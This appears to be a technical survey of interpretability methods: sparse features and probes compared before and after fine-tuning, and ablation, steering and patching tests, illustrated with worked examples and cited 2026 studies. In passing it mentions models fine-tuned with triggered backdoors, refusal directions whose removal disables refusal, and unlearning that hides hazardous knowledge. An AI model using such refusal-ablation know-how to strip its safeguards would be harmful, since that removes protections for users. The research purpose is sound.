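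Whether neurons count as sparse also depends on whether we measure the number of active neurons or their share of the total. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested that claim on 23 open models by measuring how many neurons each model had to keep active per token for its prediction loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

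These figures cover everything a model needs to predict a token, so they don't measure how widely any one concept is spread. But they illustrate why comparisons between models of different sizes should include both the number and the share of neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change a model's total number of neurons, so both always rise or fall together when one model is compared before and after.

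### Sparse features before and after fine-tuning

In their post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. Training had given the fine-tuned models specific unwanted behaviours, such as backdoors, which appear only after a trigger. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining.

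An encoding's spread can still change when fine-tuning reuses existing neurons. A concept that depended on 50 neurons in the base model could depend on 500 after fine-tuning, even if all 500 kept their original functions. With reuse, a wider spread wouldn't require new kinds of neurons, and the base model's neurons remain a reasonable basis for the comparison.

Studies that use dictionaries seem to find larger changes. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task. Chopra ran the same 100 test examples (13 for tool calling) through each model before and after training and calculated the cosine between the two activations at each token. Chopra then converted both activations into features with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, and calculated the cosine between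 the two sets of feature values. With the largest dictionary, which has 262,144 features, the final averages were:

| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
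| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that meaning changed substantially even though the activations stayed stable. The change was also less concentrated in the later layer. For the sentence task, a single direction accounted for 78.7% of the variance in the change at layer 7 but only 32.6% at layer 22. These percentages measure how the overall change is spread over directions, but not whether any particular concept came to occupy more units or features.

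Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) interpret such changes as old features becoming active in new contexts in *Feature Drift*. They trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and used them to reconstruct the activations of the chat versions. Switching from general text to chat data raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. So most of the extra error came from the change of data.

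Galichin and colleagues then looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, the overlap, meaning the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in at least one, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. The dictionaries allow 100 active features at a time, so the two models shared roughly 18 to 67 active features. Since the base dictionary still reconstructed the chat activations fairly well, the researchers argue that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing concepts.

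The low overlap calls for caution. The researchers chose these tokens because their activations had changed a lot, so we would expect little overlap. The dictionary's reconstruction error on them was also 30% to 70% as large as the difference between the two models' activations, so some of the new structure could be in the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

Their case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B again shows how much the basis matters. The refusal direction is a single direction in activation space, but they also tried to reconstruct it from the 64 features that most strongly distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the chat model. The best combination of these features had a cosine of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it captured about a quarter of the direction's squared length. Still, removing this partial reconstruction from the activations disabled refusal about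 as effectively as removing the full direction.

Only 5 of those 64 features were among the top 64 in the base model. This overlap reflects both the change in weights and a change in prompt format, so it doesn't show on its own that fine-tuning moved the concept. The chat model's activations came from the last token of its template, while the base model, which has no template, received plain text ending in a line break.

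### Whether the dictionary exaggerates the change

The same change can produce a cosine of 0.96 between activations and 0.557 between features. The 0.96 probably makes the change look smaller than it is. It corresponds to an angle of 16°, and if the two activation vectors are equally long, their difference is 28% as long as either one.

Activations also tend to have a large component that is nearly the same for every prompt. If that component made up 90% of the squared length and didn't change, an overall cosine of 0.96 would mean a cosine of only 0.6 for the rest of the activation. That is close to Chopra's figure for features, and calculating it doesn't require a dictionary. Subtracting the average activation before calculating the cosine would show how much of the gap the shared component explains.

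The dictionary could also make the change look too large. Suppose ten features are active with equal strength, and a small change in the activation replaces four of them with close neighbours. If each replacement has a cosine of 0.95 with the original, and all other pairs are at right angles, the cosine between the activations before and after the change is 0.98. The cosine between the two lists of feature values is only 0.6, because this calculation treats neighbouring features as unrelated.

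Thresholds have a similar effect. In the dictionaries that Chopra used, a feature is zero until its input passes a learned threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the input drops from 1.05 to 0.95, the feature's value drops from 1.05 to 0.

Chopra argues that the dictionary can't have caused the change because its weights stayed the same throughout. Freezing the weights rules out changes in the dictionary itself, but a frozen dictionary can still be very sensitive to small changes in the activations. It may also describe the fine-tuned model poorly, because it was trained only on the original model. Chopra found the same pattern with three dictionary sizes, but all three were trained on the original model.

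The most useful control would add random changes of the same length to the original activations and measure how far the feature cosine falls. If it falls to about 0.56, the low figure is weak evidence about fine-tuning in particular. A second control would repeat the comparison with a dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model. This should show whether the result depends on which model the dictionary fits better. Chopra's study includes neither control, so it shows that different features became active but not how unusual a change of that size is.

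### An inversion and a wider spread together

If a base-model probe inverts on the fine-tuned model and the concept now occupies many units, saying that fine-tuning moved the concept into a distributed code doesn't explain both findings, as a simple example shows.

Suppose the base model carries a concept on a single coordinate, so the base probe uses only that coordinate. After fine-tuning, the concept direction has a value of −0.6 on the old coordinate and a component of length 0.8 spread evenly over 1,000 new ones. The whole direction still has length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If the clouds are round and the fine-tuned model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.95, the old probe's d′ is −0.6 × 2.33, or −1.40, which gives an AUROC of 0.16. The participation ratio of the new direction is

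PR = 1 / (0.6⁴ + 0.8⁴/1,000) = 7.7.

Other values on the old coordinate, with the rest of the direction again spread evenly over 1,000 new ones, give:

| Value on the old coordinate | Old probe's AUROC | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 7.7 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| −0.1 | 0.43 | 926 |
| −0.3 | 0.31 | 112 |
| −0.6 | 0.16 | 7.7 |
| −1 | 0.05 | 1 |

If the concept moves entirely to a distributed code on the new coordinates, the participation ratio is 1,000 and the old probe scores 0.50, which is chance. The old probe can score below chance only if part of the concept remains on the old coordinate with its sign reversed. The larger that part is, the lower the participation ratio must be.

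The row for −0.6 also shows how the measures can disagree. The participation ratio suggests that about eight coordinates matter, but 845 are needed to account for 90% of the direction's squared length. A fresh sparse probe would score 0.84 with one coordinate, 0.84 with ten and 0.86 with a hundred, while a probe on all 1,001 would reach 0.95. A researcher who stopped at a hundred would wrongly think that the curve had levelled off at one coordinate.

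The same calculation limits which changes can explain a result. If the fine-tuned direction has a participation ratio of 1,300, no single coordinate can exceed 0.17. Given the same round clouds and own-probe AUROC, a probe that used only one coordinate of the base model would score at least 0.39 on the fine-tuned model. If the old probe scores 0.16, the base model can't have encoded the concept on a single coordinate.

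A concept that was already widely distributed has no such limit. If its direction had a participation ratio of 1,365 in the base model and fine-tuning reversed it completely, the ratio would still be 1,365 and the old probe would score 0.05. Therefore, when a strong inversion and a wide encoding occur together, the encoding was probably already wide before fine-tuning. Measuring the base model's participation ratio with enough labels would test this directly.

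## Testing by intervention where a concept is used

A probe can find a concept at a point in the network where nothing uses it, because information that one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. For example, information that layer 5 added and only layer 6 used may still be readable at layer 30. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a readable signal of this kind in Gemma, for whether an earlier gain or loss had been realised. The signal generalised beyond the prompts used to find it, but shifting the activations along its direction did not reliably change the model's risk choices.

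To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its activations during a run and see what happens to the output. They have three main ways of doing this:

- Ablation removes something. For a direction v of length one, it replaces the activation h with h − (h · v)v. For a single unit, it usually substitutes zero or the unit's average.
- Steering adds something, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push.
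- Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another.

### Redundancy

Suppose 100 units carry equal copies of a signal with independent noise, and the two class means in each unit are 0.3 standard deviations apart. The network adds up the units to reach its answer. The sum has a d′ of 0.3 × √100 = 3, so its AUROC is 0.983. A researcher can ablate some units by fixing them at their average, or patch them with values from a random example of the other class:

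| Units changed | AUROC after ablation | AUROC after patching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| 1 | 0.983 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.978 | 0.955 |
| 50 | 0.933 | 0.500 |
| 90 | 0.749 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.017 |

Ablating any one of the 100 units lowers the AUROC by less than 0.0005, so a unit-by-unit search would find nothing, even though the units together carry everything the network uses. The separate losses add up to only about 0.045, while ablating all the units together lowers the AUROC by 0.483. Ablating larger and larger groups reveals the dependence.

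In this example, ablating the one direction that weights all the units equally would also work. But a network can store a concept along more than one direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal case in which the activation is (y, y) and the probe uses only the first number. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. The network's answers collapse if it uses the first number and don't change if it uses the second. Neither outcome shows whether the network needs y, because y is still available.

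Jiang found the same problem in five types of small networks that tracked the running parity of a string of bits, the product of a series of permutations, or the nesting depth of brackets. After Jiang ablated the probe's direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On parity and permutations, the ablation lowered the networks' own performance by at most 4.9%, which many researchers would take as evidence that the networks didn't use the information.

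Jiang then removed one probe direction after another until no new probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. In nine of the ten combinations of network type and task, the networks lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. On the bracket task, however, removing 100 random directions reduced it by 31% to 64%, so a large loss is hard to interpret without comparing it to the loss from removing random directions.

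This test has limits too. In one parity run, a new probe performed at chance after 23 directions were removed, yet the network still solved the task. The information may have survived in a form that no linear probe can read.

An ablation can also have little effect because it removes almost nothing. A probe fitted on standardised units may pick out a direction along which the activations hardly vary. In a larger pretrained model, Mamba-130M, the parity direction carried no more variance than a random one, so Jiang does not interpret the 0.02% loss from removing it. Before reporting a null result, a researcher should check how much variance the ablation removed and whether a new probe can still decode the concept afterwards.

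### What replaces the ablated value

Ablation replaces the value it removes with another one. Suppose a neuron averages 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, so 4 is neutral. Setting it to zero moves it four times as far below neutral as a false statement would. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all such interventions on one scale, where +1 is the neuron's normal value, 0 is the midpoint between the classes, and −1 is the value for the opposite class. Zeroing this neuron on a true statement is a dose of −4.

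Other components may also respond to an ablation and hide part of its effect, which researchers call self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues studied self-repair in four instruction-tuned models that judged statements true or false. In each model, switching one or two neurons to their opposite-class values produced 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. A concept that probes can read in many places may therefore influence the answer through very few neurons.

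They then measured 81 later neurons and directions, chosen because their outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. For 68 of them, the contribution changed in proportion to the main neurons' signal, and 52 of these opposed it. This opposition is already present in the intact model. If a neuron adds 1.0 to the evidence for an answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.4, ablating the first neuron lowers the evidence by only 0.6, because this also removes the subtraction.

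*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this conditional behaviour as a test by removing a main circuit and then looking for components that seemed weak before but have become important. So the result of ablating one component depends on which others are still working.

### Checking a large effect

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a well-controlled test in which ablating a fitted direction reduced the number of responses that "derailed" from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of most responses, but 19 and 23 responses still derailed.

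A researcher should also try the ablation where the concept shouldn't matter. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) studied artificial lesions that make models produce impaired language. Removing a lesion's direction could undo the impairment, but in all 54 cases it also changed the undamaged model's answer. Undoing the impairment this way therefore doesn't show that the lesions worked through that direction.

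Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, much of that direction may be irrelevant to the behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues into sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B. They ablated sets of 16 features while the model judged statements under an instruction to answer wrongly. Ablating features that both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered mainly to the probe and 1% for random features. Ablating the features that mattered mainly to the probe shifted the probe's own score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

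The difference in the share of flipped answers was smaller on held-out statements, at 12% versus 8.5%. In a test of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips caused by the shared features went from "True" to "False". These features may therefore encode, at least in part, a general bias towards answering "True" rather than whether each statement is true.

### Truth probes and a scholar from 1500

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models accepted 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with a baseline of 3% to 6%. The truth probes' scores for these statements also moved towards "true". One explanation is that the persona changed what the models represented as true, and this changed their answers.

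But removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. If the persona had raised a model's acceptance rate from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would lower it only to about 57%. Ghosh also trained a truth probe at the position of the generated answer. Its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar for full sentences and with LoRA.

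Ghosh concludes that the persona affects the answer through some other feature at the answer position, but is less certain of this mechanism than of the effect, and tested only linear probes. The models may instead have stored truth redundantly along other directions and kept using those. Fitting a new probe after the removal could help decide between these explanations. Ghosh's would be more convincing if the new probe could not detect truth, but if it could, the 0% to 13% result would be weak evidence about whether the answers depended on truth.

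Under either explanation, a truth probe's agreement with a model's answers does not reliably show whether the probe's direction controls those answers. Removing that direction would not have prevented false answers in these models.

### Steering with a correlated direction

Redundancy can hide a network's use of a concept, and steering can make an unused concept look important. Suppose a model answers "yes" when its activation has a positive component along a direction r and "no" otherwise, and that this component is −1 for a particular input. A concept direction v has a cosine of 0.1 with r. On ordinary inputs, the activation varies by about 1 either way along v, which changes the component along r by only 0.1, so ablating v would rarely change an answer. But steering the input's activation by 15 along v raises its component along r by 1.5, to 0.5, which changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

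A random push of the same length wouldn't expose the error, because in 4,096 dimensions its typical cosine with r is 1/64, so it would move the deciding component by only 0.23. It is more useful to limit the push to the natural range of differences between the classes and to also ablate the same direction.

An independent researcher has proposed using this kind of ablation to test whether a behaviour depends on the direction a safety probe finds. The researcher compared difference-of-means and logistic-regression directions for refusal and sycophancy. Removing a direction that could detect and steer a behaviour sometimes failed to suppress that behaviour. In Gemma-2, removing the difference-of-means direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while removing the logistic-regression direction lowered it. In Llama-3, removing the difference-of-means direction for sycophancy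 reduced sycophancy, while removing the logistic-regression direction had no clear effect.

The researcher attributes the difference-of-means failures to properties such as length or formality, which vary within each class but also correlate with the label. The check therefore has three steps:

1. Compute the difference-of-means direction, then compute it again after removing the main axis of within-class variation.
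2. If the cosine between the two directions is at least 0.80, use the original. Otherwise, use the corrected one.
3. Remove the chosen direction at every token. Accept it only if the 95% interval for the change in behaviour lies entirely on the expected side of zero, and otherwise raise an alarm.

Across 22 test cases, the check accepted a direction in 17 and raised an alarm in 5. In Gemma-2, the corrected direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points. The researcher chose the 0.80 threshold using these same cases, but any value between 0.55 and 0.92 would have given the same decisions.

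If intervening on a concept's direction doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may still use the concept, because redundancy or self-repair can hide the effect. A change in behavior is stronger evidence than no change, but it still needs a comparison with random directions and a check that the intervention didn't damage the model generally.

### Fear neurons and a fear direction

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) compares a set of neurons with a distributed direction on the same task. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rated 65 buildings green, yellow or red from photographs taken after earthquakes. It greatly underused red, giving that rating to only 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings.

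Zhou used unrelated photographs of emotional scenes to find 256 neurons that responded to fear. Zhou also used them to compute a fear direction, the average difference between activations for frightening and neutral scenes. On the emotion task, silencing the neurons lowered the model's recall of frightening scenes (the share it identified correctly) by 0.129, while silencing random neurons had almost no effect. Adding half of the fear direction to the activations raised the share of all scenes that the model called frightening by 0.457, compared with 0.086 for a random direction.

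Zhou warns that the 0.129 and the 0.457 are not on a common scale. The first is a loss of correct answers, and the second is a greater tendency to give one answer, whether or not it is correct. Comparing them therefore can't show that the direction mattered more than the neurons for recognising fear.

The building task allows a more direct comparison, because the outcome was the same for every intervention:

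| Intervention | Change in red recall | Change in unsafe buildings found |
|---|---|---|
| Fear direction added | +0.486 | +18 |
| Random direction of the same length | +0.054 | +2 |
| Happiness direction added | +0.027 | +1 |
| 256 fear neurons doubled | +0.027 | +1 |
| 256 fear neurons silenced | +0.027 | +1 |

Neurons that mattered for recognising fear had almost no influence on the building ratings, while the distributed direction had a large influence. But the interventions also differed in location and possibly in size, not just in how widely they were spread. Zhou added the direction at layers 22 to 24, where only 51 of the 256 neurons were, and nothing ensured that doubling or silencing the neurons moved the activations as far as adding the direction did. The test also used only one model and 37 unsafe buildings.

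Steering mainly made the model more likely to choose red and didn't make it better at recognising damage. The steered model also rated 10 safer buildings red, up from none, and its d′ fell from 1.52 to 1.03. The result therefore doesn't show that the unsteered model uses a representation of fear to rate buildings.

Steering strength also mattered. On the emotion task, the model's balanced accuracy fell from 0.61 without steering to 0.34 when Zhou added the full fear difference. Zhou ruled out such strengths before the building test, because a model that answers "fear" to nearly everything would appear to respond very well to steering.

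### One vector, four behaviours

Changing a model's behaviour by pushing along a direction does not necessarily identify what that direction means. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours in a language model when added at four different strengths. One of the behaviours was writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each produced one behaviour, but their sum produced a third, unrelated behaviour.

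These results contradict the common assumptions that a larger amount of the same direction means more of the same concept and that adding two directions combines their concepts. A researcher who tested Hewitt's first vector at only one strength would have given it one of four labels, depending on the strength.

One might object that gradient descent produced these vectors for the purpose, so they may not resemble the directions a model uses on its own. Hewitt replies that nobody has shown why differences of means or sparse-autoencoder features should count as more natural, and that trained vectors steer better. But steering well isn't evidence that a vector occurs in ordinary computation, so the objection still has some force. Hewitt accepts that someone may find a good definition of naturalness that excludes these vectors, and that some directions may truly be linear.

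The experiments show that a model's response to being pushed along a direction can change completely with the strength of the push. Researchers should therefore test several strengths and check for behaviours other than the one they expect.

### Activation patching

Patching usually starts with two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a true and a false version of the same sentence. The researcher copies the activation at one layer and position from the first run into the second, and measures how far the second run's output moves toward the first's. This avoids some problems of ablation and steering because the copied values occur naturally and include every redundant encoding of the concept at that site, even those that no linear probe can read.

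Jiang found that patching at layer 22 of Mamba-130M transferred 97.5% of the output difference on the parity task, but ablating a single probe direction had no clear effect at any layer. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) similarly reports that patching activations confirmed that a site influenced the behaviour, but steering with a linear direction there had only a limited effect, which grew with steering strength.

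Patching can still miss a concept if the information also reaches the answer through other positions, or if too few units are patched, as the table for the 100 redundant units shows. A positive result may not be due to the concept, because a whole activation contains everything that differs between the two inputs. For example, patching the last position near the final layer will usually transfer the answer because the model has already computed it there.

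Patching a single direction is more specific but can mislead in another way. As Jiang notes, Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that such a patch can activate a normally dormant pathway, which changes the output as if the researcher had altered the concept.

### Where the concept is

Asking where a concept "lives" combines several questions that can have different answers. In Mamba-130M, Jiang found the following for the nesting depth of brackets:

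| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Where is it most readable? | Layer 23, where a probe reached 99.0% accuracy |
| Where does removing the probe's direction cost most? | Layer 19, where accuracy fell by 46.3 points, compared with 0.7 points at layer 23 |
| Can inserting it change the answer? | Yes, at layer 22, where patching transferred 98.4% of the output difference |

All three results can be correct, and none identifies a single place that contains the concept. The second result measures only how much the model depends on one direction. It does not show that the model could do without the concept at layer 23, because other directions there may have carried it.

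In multi-stage tasks, interventions can also test when a concept is used. Zhou's model first described the photographs and then chose a rating from its description. Adding the fear direction only during the description produced 94% of the effect on red recall, while adding it only during the choice, with the original description unchanged, produced 6%. These results show at which stage the intervention was effective, but not where the model stores fear.

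### Comparing interventions before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change any of these answers without changing the others. According to *Lagged Coupling* (2026), internal representations become readable before they affect the output, so a concept could be equally readable in two checkpoints but affect the output in only the later one. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, which made it hard to explain changes in behaviour by how strongly the features were active.

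A model can also do the reverse and keep storing information it no longer uses in its answers. Shone and Dunlap examined models fine-tuned to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

The same ablation can also mean something different in each model. Suppose a base model stores a value once, as (y, 0), and fine-tuning adds a copy, giving (y, y). Both models answer from the sum of the two numbers. Ablating the first number makes the base model's answers useless but leaves the order of the fine-tuned model's answers intact. A researcher might miss the redundancy and conclude that fine-tuning had made the concept unimportant.

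A shift in a neuron's average has a similar effect. In the earlier example, the neuron averaged 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, so zeroing it on a true statement was a dose of −4. If fine-tuning lowers both averages by 3, to 2 and 0, zeroing the neuron becomes a dose of −1. The ablation may have a much smaller effect even though the two averages still differ by 2.

To compare two models fairly, researchers should measure each intervention relative to the class difference in that model, and fit new probes to both models after ablation. They should also test the base model before attributing a mechanism to fine-tuning. When Ahmad and colleagues did this, the counterweights responded the same way in the base and instruction-tuned models, so instruction tuning had not created that response.
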